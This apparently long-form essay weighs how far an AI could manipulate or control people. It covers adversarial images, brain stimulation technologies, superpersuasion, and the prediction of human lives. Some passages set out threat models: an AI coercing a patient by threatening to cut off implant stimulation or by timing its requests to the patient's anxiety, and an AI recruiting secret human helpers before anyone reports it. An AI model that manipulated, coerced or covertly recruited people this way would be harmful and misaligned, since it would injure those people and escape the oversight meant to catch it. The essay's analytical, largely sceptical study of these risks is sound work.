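Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo obtained much larger effects that year by using a better model. They trained networks to resist adversarial changes, which makes the networks respond to images more like people do. Image changes calculated with these networks often made people report a different object, which the researchers could choose in advance, while changes calculated with ordinary networks barely affected people. The effective changes were visible but small compared with the difference between two ordinary photographs. Human vision had seemed stable partly because earlier models were not good enough to reveal its weak points.

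The method can also help people learn. In 2025 Morgan Talbot and colleagues used similar networks to choose and enhance training images for difficult visual categories, such as types of skin lesion. On ordinary test images, people who trained with these images were 33 to 72% more accurate than people who trained without this help.

Tests of this kind are easy to misread because the answer choices affect the result. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined a claim that people can guess how machines will label strange, artificial images. One image contained a bright orange curve, and a machine had labelled it a volcano. A person might choose "volcano" only because no other option involved anything orange. When the alternatives included objects with similar features, such as a lighter and a table lamp, people agreed with the machine much less often.

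### Could a short sound or image trigger a complex action?

Some people fear that an AI could find a few seconds of sound or a strange image that would make anyone who perceived it carry out a complicated act against their will. Caplan's ten words would be such a stimulus. Nobody has found one, but the idea is not absurd. Every action follows from some state of the brain, and what people see and hear changes that state. Object-recognition programs also had weaknesses that their designers did not expect.

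A simple stimulus, such as flickering light or certain patterns, can set off a seizure in people with photosensitive epilepsy, who make up about one in 4,000 people. In December 1997, a Pokémon episode with rapidly flashing colours sent about 685 viewers in Japan to hospital, most of them children. Millions of others watched it without serious harm, so the stimulus had this effect only on a small and unusually sensitive minority.

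A seizure is much easier to cause than a specific action because many different patterns of brain activity count as a seizure, which occurs when large groups of neurons fire together abnormally. Flashing lights push many cells in the visual cortex into the same rhythm, and in susceptible people the disturbance can then spread. The lights don't need to carry any information about what the person should do.

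Making someone walk to a desk, find a key and unlock a door is different, because nearly every sequence of muscle movements would fail. Suppose the act takes 20 steps, each with ten options. Picking the right sequence takes about 66 bits, which a short recording can easily carry. The difficulty is that something in the listener's brain would have to translate the sound into those particular movements, and adjust them if the key was not where it should be.

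People have mechanisms that turn short signals into actions. A loud bang makes almost everyone flinch, but a flinch is brief and much the same every time. A fire alarm can produce more complex behaviour, such as getting a whole office to walk down the stairs and gather in the car park, but the workers have learned what the alarm means and can choose to ignore it. The kind of trigger people fear would have to produce behaviour that complex as automatically as a bang produces a flinch, without any earlier training, and no known stimulus does that.

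Finding such a trigger would also be very hard, even if one existed. An attacker can test a recognition program millions of times, and it will give the same answer to the same image each time. A person's response depends on their memories, mood and recent thoughts, and they will remember earlier attempts. The attacker would therefore have to search almost entirely on a model of that person's brain. They would need to try stimuli unlike anything in the model's training data, and Dezfouli and colleagues warn that predictions are least reliable for such stimuli.

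Gaziv's results are the best evidence against that objection, since image changes calculated using only a model worked on people the first time they saw them. But recognising an object takes a fraction of a second and works much the same way in most people, whereas unlocking a door against one's will would involve goals and memories that differ from person to person. A more capable AI could build better models and might find stronger effects on perception, attention or mood than researchers have found. It would have a better chance of getting someone to carry out a complex act if it could talk to them over weeks or months, because it could use each reply to correct its model.

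## Changing brain activity directly with devices

An electrode in the right place can close a person's hand whether or not they want it to, while no known sight or sound can make people carry out a complicated act against their will. A device doesn't need an input that works through the senses, but it does have to affect the right cells. Existing devices can move muscles, make people see flashes of light and change their moods, but none has given a person a belief that someone else chose.

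### How stimulation acts on neurons

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 thousandths of a volt more negative than its surroundings. If that difference shrinks enough, channels in the cell's membrane open and the neuron fires. Stimulation pushes neurons towards or away from this threshold.

Implanted electrodes change brain activity with an electric current. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a common treatment for Parkinson's disease, a surgeon places thin wires far below the cortex and connects them to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. The current also excites nerve fibres that pass the electrode, so it can affect cells several centimetres away.

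Two other electrical methods need no surgery. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the head to deliver brief magnetic pulses, which induce currents in the cortex below. These currents can be strong enough to make a thumb twitch. Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current between pads on the scalp. This makes neurons slightly more or less likely to fire but does not normally make them fire on its own.

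Focused ultrasound uses pressure waves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound neuromodulation in brain disorders*, explain that the waves deform cell membranes and act on channels that respond to mechanical force. The device aims the waves so that they meet at one spot, which cannot be much smaller than their wavelength:

λ = c / f

Sound travels through the brain at about 1,500 metres per second, so at a frequency of 500,000 hertz its wavelength is 3 millimetres. A higher frequency would focus the sound on a smaller spot, but the skull would absorb and distort more of it.

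In optogenetics, the light-based method, researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, often one from algae. Depending on the protein, light then makes those neurons fire or silences them, while unmodified neighbours do not respond.

| Method | Surgery | Reach | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Yes | Anywhere a surgeon can safely place one | Hundreds of thousands of cells with a typical clinical electrode |
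| TMS | No | Mainly the outer few centimetres | About a centimetre |
| tDCS | No | Broad areas | Several centimetres |
| Focused ultrasound | Usually no | Deep structures as well as cortex | A few millimetres |
| Optogenetics | Yes, plus gene transfer | About a millimetre from the light source, sometimes more | Chosen types of cell, or even single cells |

### What electrodes make people feel and do

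Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Doctors then pass current through the electrodes and ask what the patient notices. Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, analysed the results from 1,537 sites in 67 patients. Stimulation had a noticeable effect at only 37.3% of the sites, and the rate varied widely between brain networks.

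| Network | Main role | Sites tested | Sites with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | Movement and touch | 291 | 54.6% |
| Visual | Sight | 182 | 51.7% |
| Salience | Noticing important events | 210 | 49.5% |
| Dorsal attention | Directing attention | 71 | 39.4% |
| Frontoparietal | Planning and control | 169 | 32.0% |
| Limbic | Emotion and memory | 195 | 24.1% |
| Default | Memory, daydreaming, thinking about oneself | 419 | 20.8% |

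In the first two networks, nearly nine in ten effects matched the network's role. Patients twitched, felt tingling or saw flickering lights. One felt an urge to squeeze their fingers, which then closed by themselves. Effects in the higher networks were rarer but more varied, and included fear, sexual arousal and changes in the appearance of a doctor's face. Pain is especially rare. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* cites a study in which only 60 of 4,160 cortical stimulations caused it.

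The doctors also pretended to stimulate 116 times, and patients reported an effect 11 times. One patient accounted for five of those reports, so most patients' reports were reliable. Weak current does not explain the silent sites either, because on average they received more current than it took to produce effects elsewhere in the same network.

Fox and colleagues think the arrangement of the cells may explain the difference. Neighbouring neurons in visual cortex respond to similar things, so exciting them together produces a clear signal. In the higher networks, neighbours respond to different combinations of things. A clinical electrode directly influences about 500,000 cells, so it is a crude tool for activating a pattern spread thinly among them.

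The study relied on what resting patients noticed, though. Current at a site where they reported nothing might still have changed how they would have made a decision. The study could not have detected such an unnoticed change, which a manipulator would value more than a flash of light.

Stimulation can also change what people want to do. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated patients' parietal cortex, and the patients felt a desire to move. With stronger current, some believed they had moved, although their muscles had not. In 2013 Josef Parvizi and colleagues used stimulation to produce a feeling of determination in two patients, one of whom compared it to driving into a storm.

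### Memories that may not be memories

In 1934 the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the temporal lobe of a 14-year-old girl, who cried out that people were yelling at her. When he asked, she said she could hear her mother and brothers. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) counts about 112 published patients with similar experiences. In one trial, stimulating the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, produced such experiences in 20 of 42 people with Alzheimer's disease. One patient recalled helping a man find something on his property when stimulated at 7 volts, and at 10 volts added that it had happened at night, around Halloween.

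Penfield thought that stimulating a patient's brain replayed a record stored there. Sjöberg argues that many of the patients' experiences may be false memories. Current near the auditory cortex could create a vague sound, which the patient interprets as a familiar voice, perhaps helped by the surgeon's questions. In a controlled test, stimulation during recall made people more likely to claim they had seen faces or lines that nobody had shown them. Researchers can't settle which explanation is right without independent records of the patients' lives, but under both explanations the surgeon did not choose what the patient experienced.

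### Closed-loop treatment of depression

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) for depression has a mixed record. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes one trial in which 10 of 25 patients improved significantly, and two larger trials that stopped early because active stimulation had done no better than the control condition. One possible reason is that patients need stimulation in different places. UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021) reports that, in a single patient, stimulating one site eased anxiety, while stimulating others raised energy or restored pleasure.

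Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, used this kind of mapping to treat one woman's depression. They used temporary electrodes for several days to look for a signal that accompanied her worst symptoms and a site where stimulation relieved them. The signal was fast activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. They then implanted a permanent device that detected this activity and responded by stimulating a region involved in motivation for six seconds, up to 300 times a day.

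One patient with treatment-resistant depression had tried about 20 combinations of medicines without success before receiving deep-brain stimulation. She said her suicidal thoughts disappeared within a few weeks, according to BBRF's *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression*. One patient's recovery cannot show how much of the benefit came from the stimulation. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also pointed out that mapping the brain for this treatment requires traumatic surgery and can test only a few sites.

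Later results are encouraging but still limited. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports that the same project had enrolled four people, in whom stimulation gave repeatable, immediate relief and intermittent use sustained that relief. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a separate study in which 26 people improved during a phase when they knew they were receiving stimulation. The electrodes also recorded a signal that tracked their passing anxiety, which a future closed-loop system might use.

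### Artificial sight and touch

*Evoking artificial speech perception through invasive brain stimulation for brain-computer interfaces* distinguishes "modulation", which alters existing activity, from "encoding", which introduces a new perception. Treatments for depression use modulation, while sensory prostheses use encoding and come closest to sending a person specific information.

Electrical current in the visual cortex produces phosphenes, small spots of light at predictable positions. Switching on several electrodes at once to draw a letter tends to merge the spots into a blob. In 2020, Michael Beauchamp and colleagues swept the current across the electrodes, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm, and both sighted and blind participants could recognise the shapes. The following year, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a woman who had been blind for 16 years could identify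 some letters through 96 implanted microelectrodes.

An eye implant called PRIMA has done better. A chip 2 millimetres wide is placed under the retina of people with macular degeneration, and special glasses project an infrared image onto it. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people assessed after a year had a meaningful gain in visual acuity. The chip delivers a simple image to an early stage of vision, and the brain interprets it.

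Touch works in a similar way. Quanta Magazine's *Can Machines Control Our Brains?* describes how Nathan Copeland, who is paralysed, shook President Obama's hand with a robotic arm. Sensors in the robotic fingers controlled electrodes in his sensory cortex, so he felt the grip. These devices create sensations, but the person still decides how to interpret them. A blind man who reads "your house is on fire" through an implant can doubt the message as easily as if someone had told him.

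### Focused ultrasound in 2026

Ultrasound attracts investors because it might reach deep brain structures without electrodes. *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026), a report in the Italian newspaper Avvenire, describes Merge Labs, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. The company wants to use ultrasound to record and alter brain activity. Its hardware may still have to go under the skull or behind an opening in it, because bone distorts ultrasound. According to the newspaper, solid results are more than a decade away.

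So far the clinical evidence comes mostly from small studies. NYU Langone's *Gentle Brain Ultrasound May Help Ease Delusions in Schizophrenia* (2026) reports on ten patients who each had one real and one sham session, without knowing which was which. Their delusion scores fell by an average of 1.2 points after the real session and rose by 0.4 after the sham, and the difference lasted up to a week. This is the nearest ultrasound has come to changing beliefs, but it weakened the patients' existing delusions and did not target a particular belief.

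Nobody yet knows the best settings for ultrasound stimulation. *Parameter-Determined Effects* notes that researchers still disagree about which ones excite neurons and which inhibit them. In a trial that began in October 2026, an optimisation algorithm chooses among seven deep targets and various settings, within fixed limits, for people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, according to Metro Today's *Ultrasuoni nel cervello*. Each person has three to ten sessions, about a week apart. Even ten sessions aren't enough to try every target twice on the same person, so a better algorithm would still have very little feedback from each brain. Every session uses active stimulation, so the trial can't show how much of any improvement is a placebo effect.

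### Writing perceptions and memories in mice

Researchers have changed brain activity most precisely by using light in animals. In 2013, Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues gave mice a false memory. They had modified the mice so that neurons active in part of the hippocampus during a chosen period would start making a light-sensitive protein. During that period, the mice explored a harmless box. The next day, in a different box, the researchers used light to reactivate those neurons while giving the mice mild electric shocks to the feet. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze in fear, although nothing bad had happened to them there.

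In 2019, Gisella Vetere and colleagues went further by creating a memory in mice entirely through brain stimulation. They activated the neurons that respond to a particular smell together with a pathway that signals something good or bad. When the mice later encountered the real smell for the first time, they sought it out or avoided it.

Other experiments that year imitated the effects of seeing. James Marshel and colleagues trained mice to respond differently to vertical and horizontal stripes and recorded which visual neurons responded more strongly to each. They then used patterns of light to activate no more than about 20 of those neurons, and the mice responded as though they had seen the matching stripes. Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues found that stimulating as few as two well-chosen neurons could activate the rest of a group.

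All this depended on access that nobody has to a human brain:

- genetic modification of the neurons;
- a glass window in the skull or an optical fibre in the brain;
- earlier recording or labelling of the same cells in the same animal, or a known group of cells that responds to one smell.

The perception experiments also needed weeks of training so that researchers could tell from the mice's behavior what the stimulation had done. But a mouse that licks at the right moment may not have seen stripes as it normally would.

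Doctors have taken a first step in people by treating the eye. In 2021, José-Alain Sahel and colleagues reported that a blind man who had received a gene for a light-sensitive protein could locate objects while wearing special goggles. Light reaches the retina through the pupil, but getting it to most of the brain would require surgery.

### Why writing is harder than reading

A decoder can miss most of the neurons involved in a thought and still identify it. Suppose it has to tell two equally likely thoughts apart, and each neuron gives a weak clue. If d is the difference in a neuron's average activity between the two thoughts, divided by its random variation, and the neurons vary independently, then n neurons give

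P(correct) = Φ(d√n / 2)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. With d = 0.2, the decoder is right 98% of the time with 400 neurons and 84% of the time with 100. Losing three quarters of the cells therefore makes the decoder less accurate but still useful. It can even use cells that merely accompany the thought without helping to produce it. Stimulating those cells might do nothing.

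The neuroscientist Timothy Buschman told Quanta Magazine that he would know which brain region to target to insert a thought, but not which neuron, and that the same neuron would do different things in different people. He added that just 300 neurons, each either on or off, have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the known universe. Decoders work despite this number of states, because many states have the same meaning and nobody has to try them all. The differences between people are a bigger obstacle, because what a system learns from one brain may not show which cells to stimulate in another.

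Implanting a belief is harder than producing a perception. To make a woman believe that her brother had stolen from her, a device would have to find the cells that represent her brother and those that represent the theft, then activate them together in a way that strengthened the connections between them. It would have to do this without strengthening thousands of other connections, such as one between the theft and her sister. She would also have to keep believing it after she checked her bank balance and found no money missing. Reliable control would seem to require identifying and reaching all the cells that carry the belief in her brain.

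The experiments on mice suggest that this requirement could be relaxed, because a device might not have to reach every cell in a group if a few can activate the rest. Ramirez's team also needed only to link two things the mouse's brain could already represent. So no obvious law of nature prevents inserting a simple association into a person's brain. A more intelligent system might be better at working out which cells to stimulate, but it would first need recordings detailed enough to identify them, and then a device that could stimulate them individually. A clinical electrode that affects half a million cells can't single out particular ones, whatever software controls it.

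### Control of devices people already have

In 1963 the neuroscientist José Delgado stood in a bullring and stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. He presented this as control over aggression, but critics argued that the current might only have disrupted the bull's movements.

More than 200,000 people have had DBS implants, and many newer models communicate wirelessly with a doctor's equipment. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay published by MIT, warns of "brainjacking", in which an intruder alters the stimulation or steals recordings. It also points out that, even without an intruder, a learning controller could drift from safe behaviour, or misread the patient's brain activity and respond wrongly.

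An AI that controlled such an implant could do serious harm. Switching off the current might bring back a tremor within minutes, and the AI could threaten to do this. Stimulation can also affect mood. In 1999 doctors in Paris described a woman with Parkinson's disease who became deeply sad within seconds when current reached the wrong spot, and said she no longer wanted to live. She recovered soon after they stopped the current. If the implant also recorded brain activity, an AI that was talking to the patient might wait for a signal of anxiety before making a request.

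The essay claims that there are no practical obstacles to moving from stabilising someone's mood to "nudging" them. That may be nearly true of mood in a patient whose doctors have already mapped the right sites. But most implants are in places chosen to treat movement disorders, and the large depression trials failed to show a benefit even with cooperative patients and expert staff. Making someone sad or restless is also a poor way to get them to sign a particular contract, so the AI would still have to persuade or threaten them.

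The essay proposes several defences. The implant could process raw recordings itself and send out only simple commands, so a stolen transmission would reveal little. Doctors could approve a safe range of voltages, frequencies and pulse lengths, and any attempt to go outside it would trigger a review. They could also keep earlier versions of the software and restore one if the controller began to misbehave. These limits have to operate somewhere the AI cannot change them. They would also not prevent every harm, because the AI could withhold stimulation while staying within any safe range of voltages. Patients can often switch off unwanted stimulation with a handheld controller, but switching it off doesn't help someone who needs stimulation.

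### Would merging with AI help people keep up?

Some people want far more capable implants for healthy users. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) summarise Elon Musk's argument that AI will make humans obsolete unless they radically enhance themselves by merging with it. They add that how this would happen is much less clear. They also list dangers, including infection, brain damage and hijacking, and warn that soldiers in particular might be pressured to accept implants.

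niplav collects some more specific hopes. An implant might let people look up facts in the middle of a conversation, hold more items in mind at once, or send a complicated idea to someone else without having to explain it. It might also help them follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice when something is wrong.

Present devices write information into the brain far too slowly for this. Beauchamp's blind participants recognised at most 86 shapes a minute. Even if each shape could have been any of the 26 letters, that would be less than 7 bits per second. A sighted person reading 250 words a minute on a screen takes in about 70 bits per second, at 17 bits a word.

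Much faster and more precise writing to the brain would change that, but it would also make the user easier to hijack. A channel that could put a useful idea in someone's mind without their reading or hearing it might also put a harmful one there before they could question it. niplav notes that restricting the channel to a few bits and specific brain regions would make it less useful without necessarily making it safe. The hoped-for benefits and the danger therefore depend largely on the same technical progress, and people would need a trustworthy AI before it made sense to connect themselves to one.

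A read-only implant avoids most of this exposure and could let its user give instructions faster, as speech implants already do for people who cannot talk. But niplav argues that a fixed gain in speed would not let people keep up with AI for long. If an implant made someone twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage would vanish once the AI became twice as capable, and the human would again be the slowest part of the system.

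## How much further greater intelligence could take it

Superpersuasion is the ability to persuade clearly better than the most persuasive humans can. AI systems already beat skilled persuaders in short text conversations about policies and donations, but nobody knows how much further a more intelligent system could go. One online essay arranges the possibilities as a ladder, and its author would be surprised if any AI reached the top two rungs.

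| Level | What the persuader can do | Main doubt about an AI reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Convince people of some things, but less well than a friend or a decent salesman | None, since the author thinks AI is already there |
| Ordinary human | Match a good car salesman, or a relative who really wants something | An AI has little to offer in return, such as money, status or company |
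| Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to a new cause | Famous leaders may have owed more to their circumstances than to skill |
| Mass personalised charisma | Do this to huge numbers of people at once, in the way that suits each of them | Tailoring may add little, and society could restrict the AI's access to people |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means they don't understand | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
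| Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything their body is capable of | Brains may be too unpredictable, too costly to simulate and too hard to observe |

The author argues that intelligence can't always make up for a lack of information or of ways to act. In the author's example, a chess program far stronger than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. Skill can still make up for a surprisingly large handicap. A version of the chess program Leela that starts without its queen has won fast games against grandmasters, though no program could win with only a king.

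People often mean different things by "superpersuasion". Some mean only talk that makes a listener agree, while others include bribery, blackmail and deception. An AI that earned money could pay people, which would remove one of the doubts in the table without making the AI any better at arguing.

Other sceptics think persuasion has a low ceiling. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so extra intelligence doesn't help. In chess, there is almost always a stronger player. Sceptics think politics and sales are closer to noughts and crosses because luck and timing matter so much, and they note that hardly any politician has risen to power repeatedly in different settings. Our ancestors' survival depended on persuasion but not on algebra, so evolution may also have brought humans close to the ceiling in persuasion. In the trials, AI outperformed skilled humans, which shows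 there is some room for improvement, although much of its lead came from writing faster.

### What a person's behaviour reveals

To control someone completely, an AI would presumably need a very detailed model of their brain, and their behaviour may reveal too little to build one. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. (The earlier figure of 17 bits a word for speech implants treats all words as equally likely.) A champion who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds, before solving it blindfolded, takes in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. Zheng and Meister therefore expect that even a high-bandwidth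 implant would let a healthy person exchange only about 10 bits per second with a computer.

At that rate, someone who is awake for 16 hours (57,600 seconds) a day and lives for 80 years produces

10 × 57,600 × 365 × 80 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits

or about 2 gigabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and Zheng and Meister allow 5 bits for the strength of each. That makes 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, about 30,000 times as much as a lifetime of behaviour could reveal.

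According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit of 10 bits per second for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would give a vastly higher rate.

The estimate also leaves out much that an observer could use. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. It excludes a typist's hesitation before the word "fine", though an AI might learn a lot from that pause. Even at a hundred times the estimated rate, an observer would get only a three-hundredth of the information in the synapses.

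That may matter less than it seems, because most of the detail in the synapses could be redundant. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who learned 10 bits per second nonstop for a century would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The human genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. On these figures, a brain with room for 50 terabytes would never need to store more than about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of its capacity. But the calculation ignores random variation in how each brain grows, and synapses may not be the right thing to count. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts*, doubts that they alone hold lasting memories. One reason is that fruit-fly larvae trained to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although metamorphosis takes apart the relevant connections.

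Steering someone doesn't require a copy of them. A host who wants a neighbour to come to a party may only need to know whether she is free on Saturday and whether her ex-husband will be there. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates that English conversation carries about 13 bits per second, after allowing for what a listener can predict from context. At that rate, someone who talked with an AI for an hour a day, and spoke for half of that time, would reveal about 8.5 million bits in a year, while sorting a person into one of 100 psychological types takes fewer than seven bits.

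The difficulty is getting the right information. A year of chat about football and recipes might never touch on a person's ex-husband. A more intelligent system could ask better questions and infer more from each answer, but it couldn't discover a preference that the person hasn't formed yet.

### Why lives are hard to predict

Even rich information about people has produced poor forecasts of what happens to them. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report on the Fragile Families Challenge. In this contest, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, mostly collected between the child's birth and age nine, and they knew the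 outcomes for half of the families. The organisers scored predictions for other families with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be if the forecaster always predicted the average. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

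Those six outcomes were not unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much more predictable, including height, at 0.62, and household income, at 0.53. The median gain in R² over a model with a single variable was only 0.01. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and data from about 2,100 families, so newer methods or larger datasets might do better.

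To find out why the forecasts failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They split the expected error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

X is everything the forecaster knows about a person, f(X) is the forecast and Y is what happens. The first term on the right measures how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data, and only different data can reduce it. The second term is the forecaster's error in estimating the average outcome for such people, which a better method can reduce.

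The best algorithm predicted that a boy the researchers call Charles would have an average grade of 3.15 out of 4, but his average was 1.75. He attended an online school that term from his family's basement, where he often played video games. A girl they call Bella began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly. Both events happened after the surveys used for the forecasts. An AI in regular contact with Charles could have noticed the video games. It could not have foreseen the death of Bella's father, but it would probably have learned of it within days.

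Some researchers expected much larger datasets to solve the problem. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on health and employment records covering six million people in Denmark. When it predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years, it scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 11% better than earlier methods. They concluded that accurate individual predictions are possible. *LifeSentence* (2026) adapts the approach to smaller surveys by describing each life event in a sentence and training an existing language model on those sentences. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* found that, in a sample of people born in Britain in 1958, language models could predict cognitive ability and education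 from essays about as well as genetic data or expert assessments could.

A contest about births suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, had 147 researchers predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. They scored the models by

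F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of predicted parents who had a child, and recall is the share of actual parents whom the model identified. The best model trained on government records of about four million people scored 0.59. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57. The best model trained on a survey scored 0.76, although it had known outcomes for fewer than 1,000 people. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier, but the model still scored 0.63 after the researchers adjusted for this.

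The survey, unlike the government records, asked people whether they intended to have children. A model that used only their answers scored 0.64 before that adjustment. An AI that talks to people can ask them too, though they may not answer truthfully if they suspect its motives.

Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure. They found that even a forecaster who knew everyone's age, partnership status and unchanging intentions would score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey sample. Better methods and data could close some of the gap between 0.76 and that ceiling. Exceeding it would require predicting biological events that are random in practice.

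### Steering without a long forecast

Forecasting someone's life six years ahead is harder than influencing it as the years pass. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If an initial error e₀ grows at rate λ, the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit Δ, at time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ / e₀)

When errors grow exponentially, better measurements extend a forecast only a little. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days. Nobody has shown that human lives follow this pattern, but small events can also have large effects on them.

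An AI that talked to a person every day could respond to each surprise as it came up, so it wouldn't need to predict their behavior far ahead. Unpredictability is therefore a much bigger problem for a plan that depends on one message than for one that relies on months of contact. But the corrections have to come in time. A daily evening chat would be too late to stop someone who loses their temper and resigns at lunchtime.

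### The cost of simulating a brain

With an accurate simulation of someone's brain, an AI could test thousands of approaches before trying one on the person. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites a 1989 estimate by Merkle that the brain performs 10¹² to 10¹⁵ logical operations per second. *Artificial Stupidity* cites an upper figure from Bostrom of 10¹⁷. An AI chip of the kind data centres bought in 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so matching even the highest figure would take about 100 chips.

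Those figures estimate how much computation the brain does, but simulating its cells could take far more. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the neurons' detailed electrical behaviour would take about 10²² operations per second, or ten million such chips. A more intelligent system might find shortcuts that greatly reduce the computation needed.

A more intelligent AI would still need data on the particular brain. In 2024, researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. The data took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger than that sample. The researchers had to cut the tissue into thin slices, so nobody could use this method to map a living person's brain.

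Behaviour can't fill the gap, because many different brains could produce the same behaviour. The source for the ladder compares them to a Windows computer and a Linux computer that look alike to the user, but an attack that works on one usually fails on the other. This is a good argument against a secret trigger that exploits the brain's wiring, but a weaker one against persuasion, which works through beliefs and wishes that people discuss openly, much as a user can operate either computer with a keyboard.

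Language models can substitute for a simulated brain and take less computing power, because they imitate what people say without modelling neurons. But the digital twins described earlier resembled real people only loosely, so an AI that practised on them might learn tactics that fail to persuade the actual person.

### Differences between people

The author of the ladder also doubts that an AI would gain much by dividing people more finely than about 100 types. A simple model shows what the gain from tailoring depends on. Suppose an AI can choose among n messages, whose effects on a particular person vary with standard deviation σ, and its predictions have correlation r with the true effects. If everything is normally distributed and the messages are independent, the message it picks will beat an average one by

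gain = r σ m(n)

where m(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.5 for 100 messages and 3.9 for 10,000. With r = .2, a choice of 100 messages gives a gain of 0.5σ. Writing a hundred times as many raises it to 0.77σ, but doubling the correlation to .4 raises it to 1σ without any new messages. An AI can write 10,000 messages easily. To improve its predictions, it would probably need to see how this person, or people very like them, had responded before.

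If people are much alike, σ is small and tailoring achieves little, but the AI can learn from one person what will work on the next. Tailoring could achieve a lot if people differ greatly, but other people's data would then be less useful. So a sceptic can't argue both that people are too varied to model and that they are too similar for a model to help. In the large British persuasion trials, personal information added less than half a point to the effect. This could be because σ was small or because r was, and the trials do not show which.

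### Suspicion, rivals and adaptation

People resist when they notice that someone is trying to control them. They learn to recognise the style of AI-written text, and they warn each other about scams. A family that sees a relative acting strangely may start asking questions the same day. But AI could also adapt, and faster than earlier propagandists, who had to wait months for unreliable signs of what had worked. An essay on AI persuasion tools makes this point, but still predicts that progress will be gradual and that defences will improve as well.

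Secrecy makes the problem harder. Suppose an AI needs one person to help with something illicit, and each person it approaches agrees with probability p or reports it with probability q. If it keeps asking, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is

p / (p + q)

If an AI asks people at random for help, and one in 10,000 would agree while one in 1,000 would report the request, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is about 9%. Access to a billion people doesn't improve that chance. A more intelligent system could choose whom to approach more carefully, or make the request look innocent. Reports also matter only if somebody acts on them.

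Competing messages may also weaken an AI's influence. If every political party had an equally persuasive AI, their efforts might partly cancel out, as opposing advertising campaigns do. However, the essay on persuasion tools predicts that access will be unequal, with the largest movements having the most money and data to improve their tools.

More intelligence and more data would reduce these obstacles in different ways:

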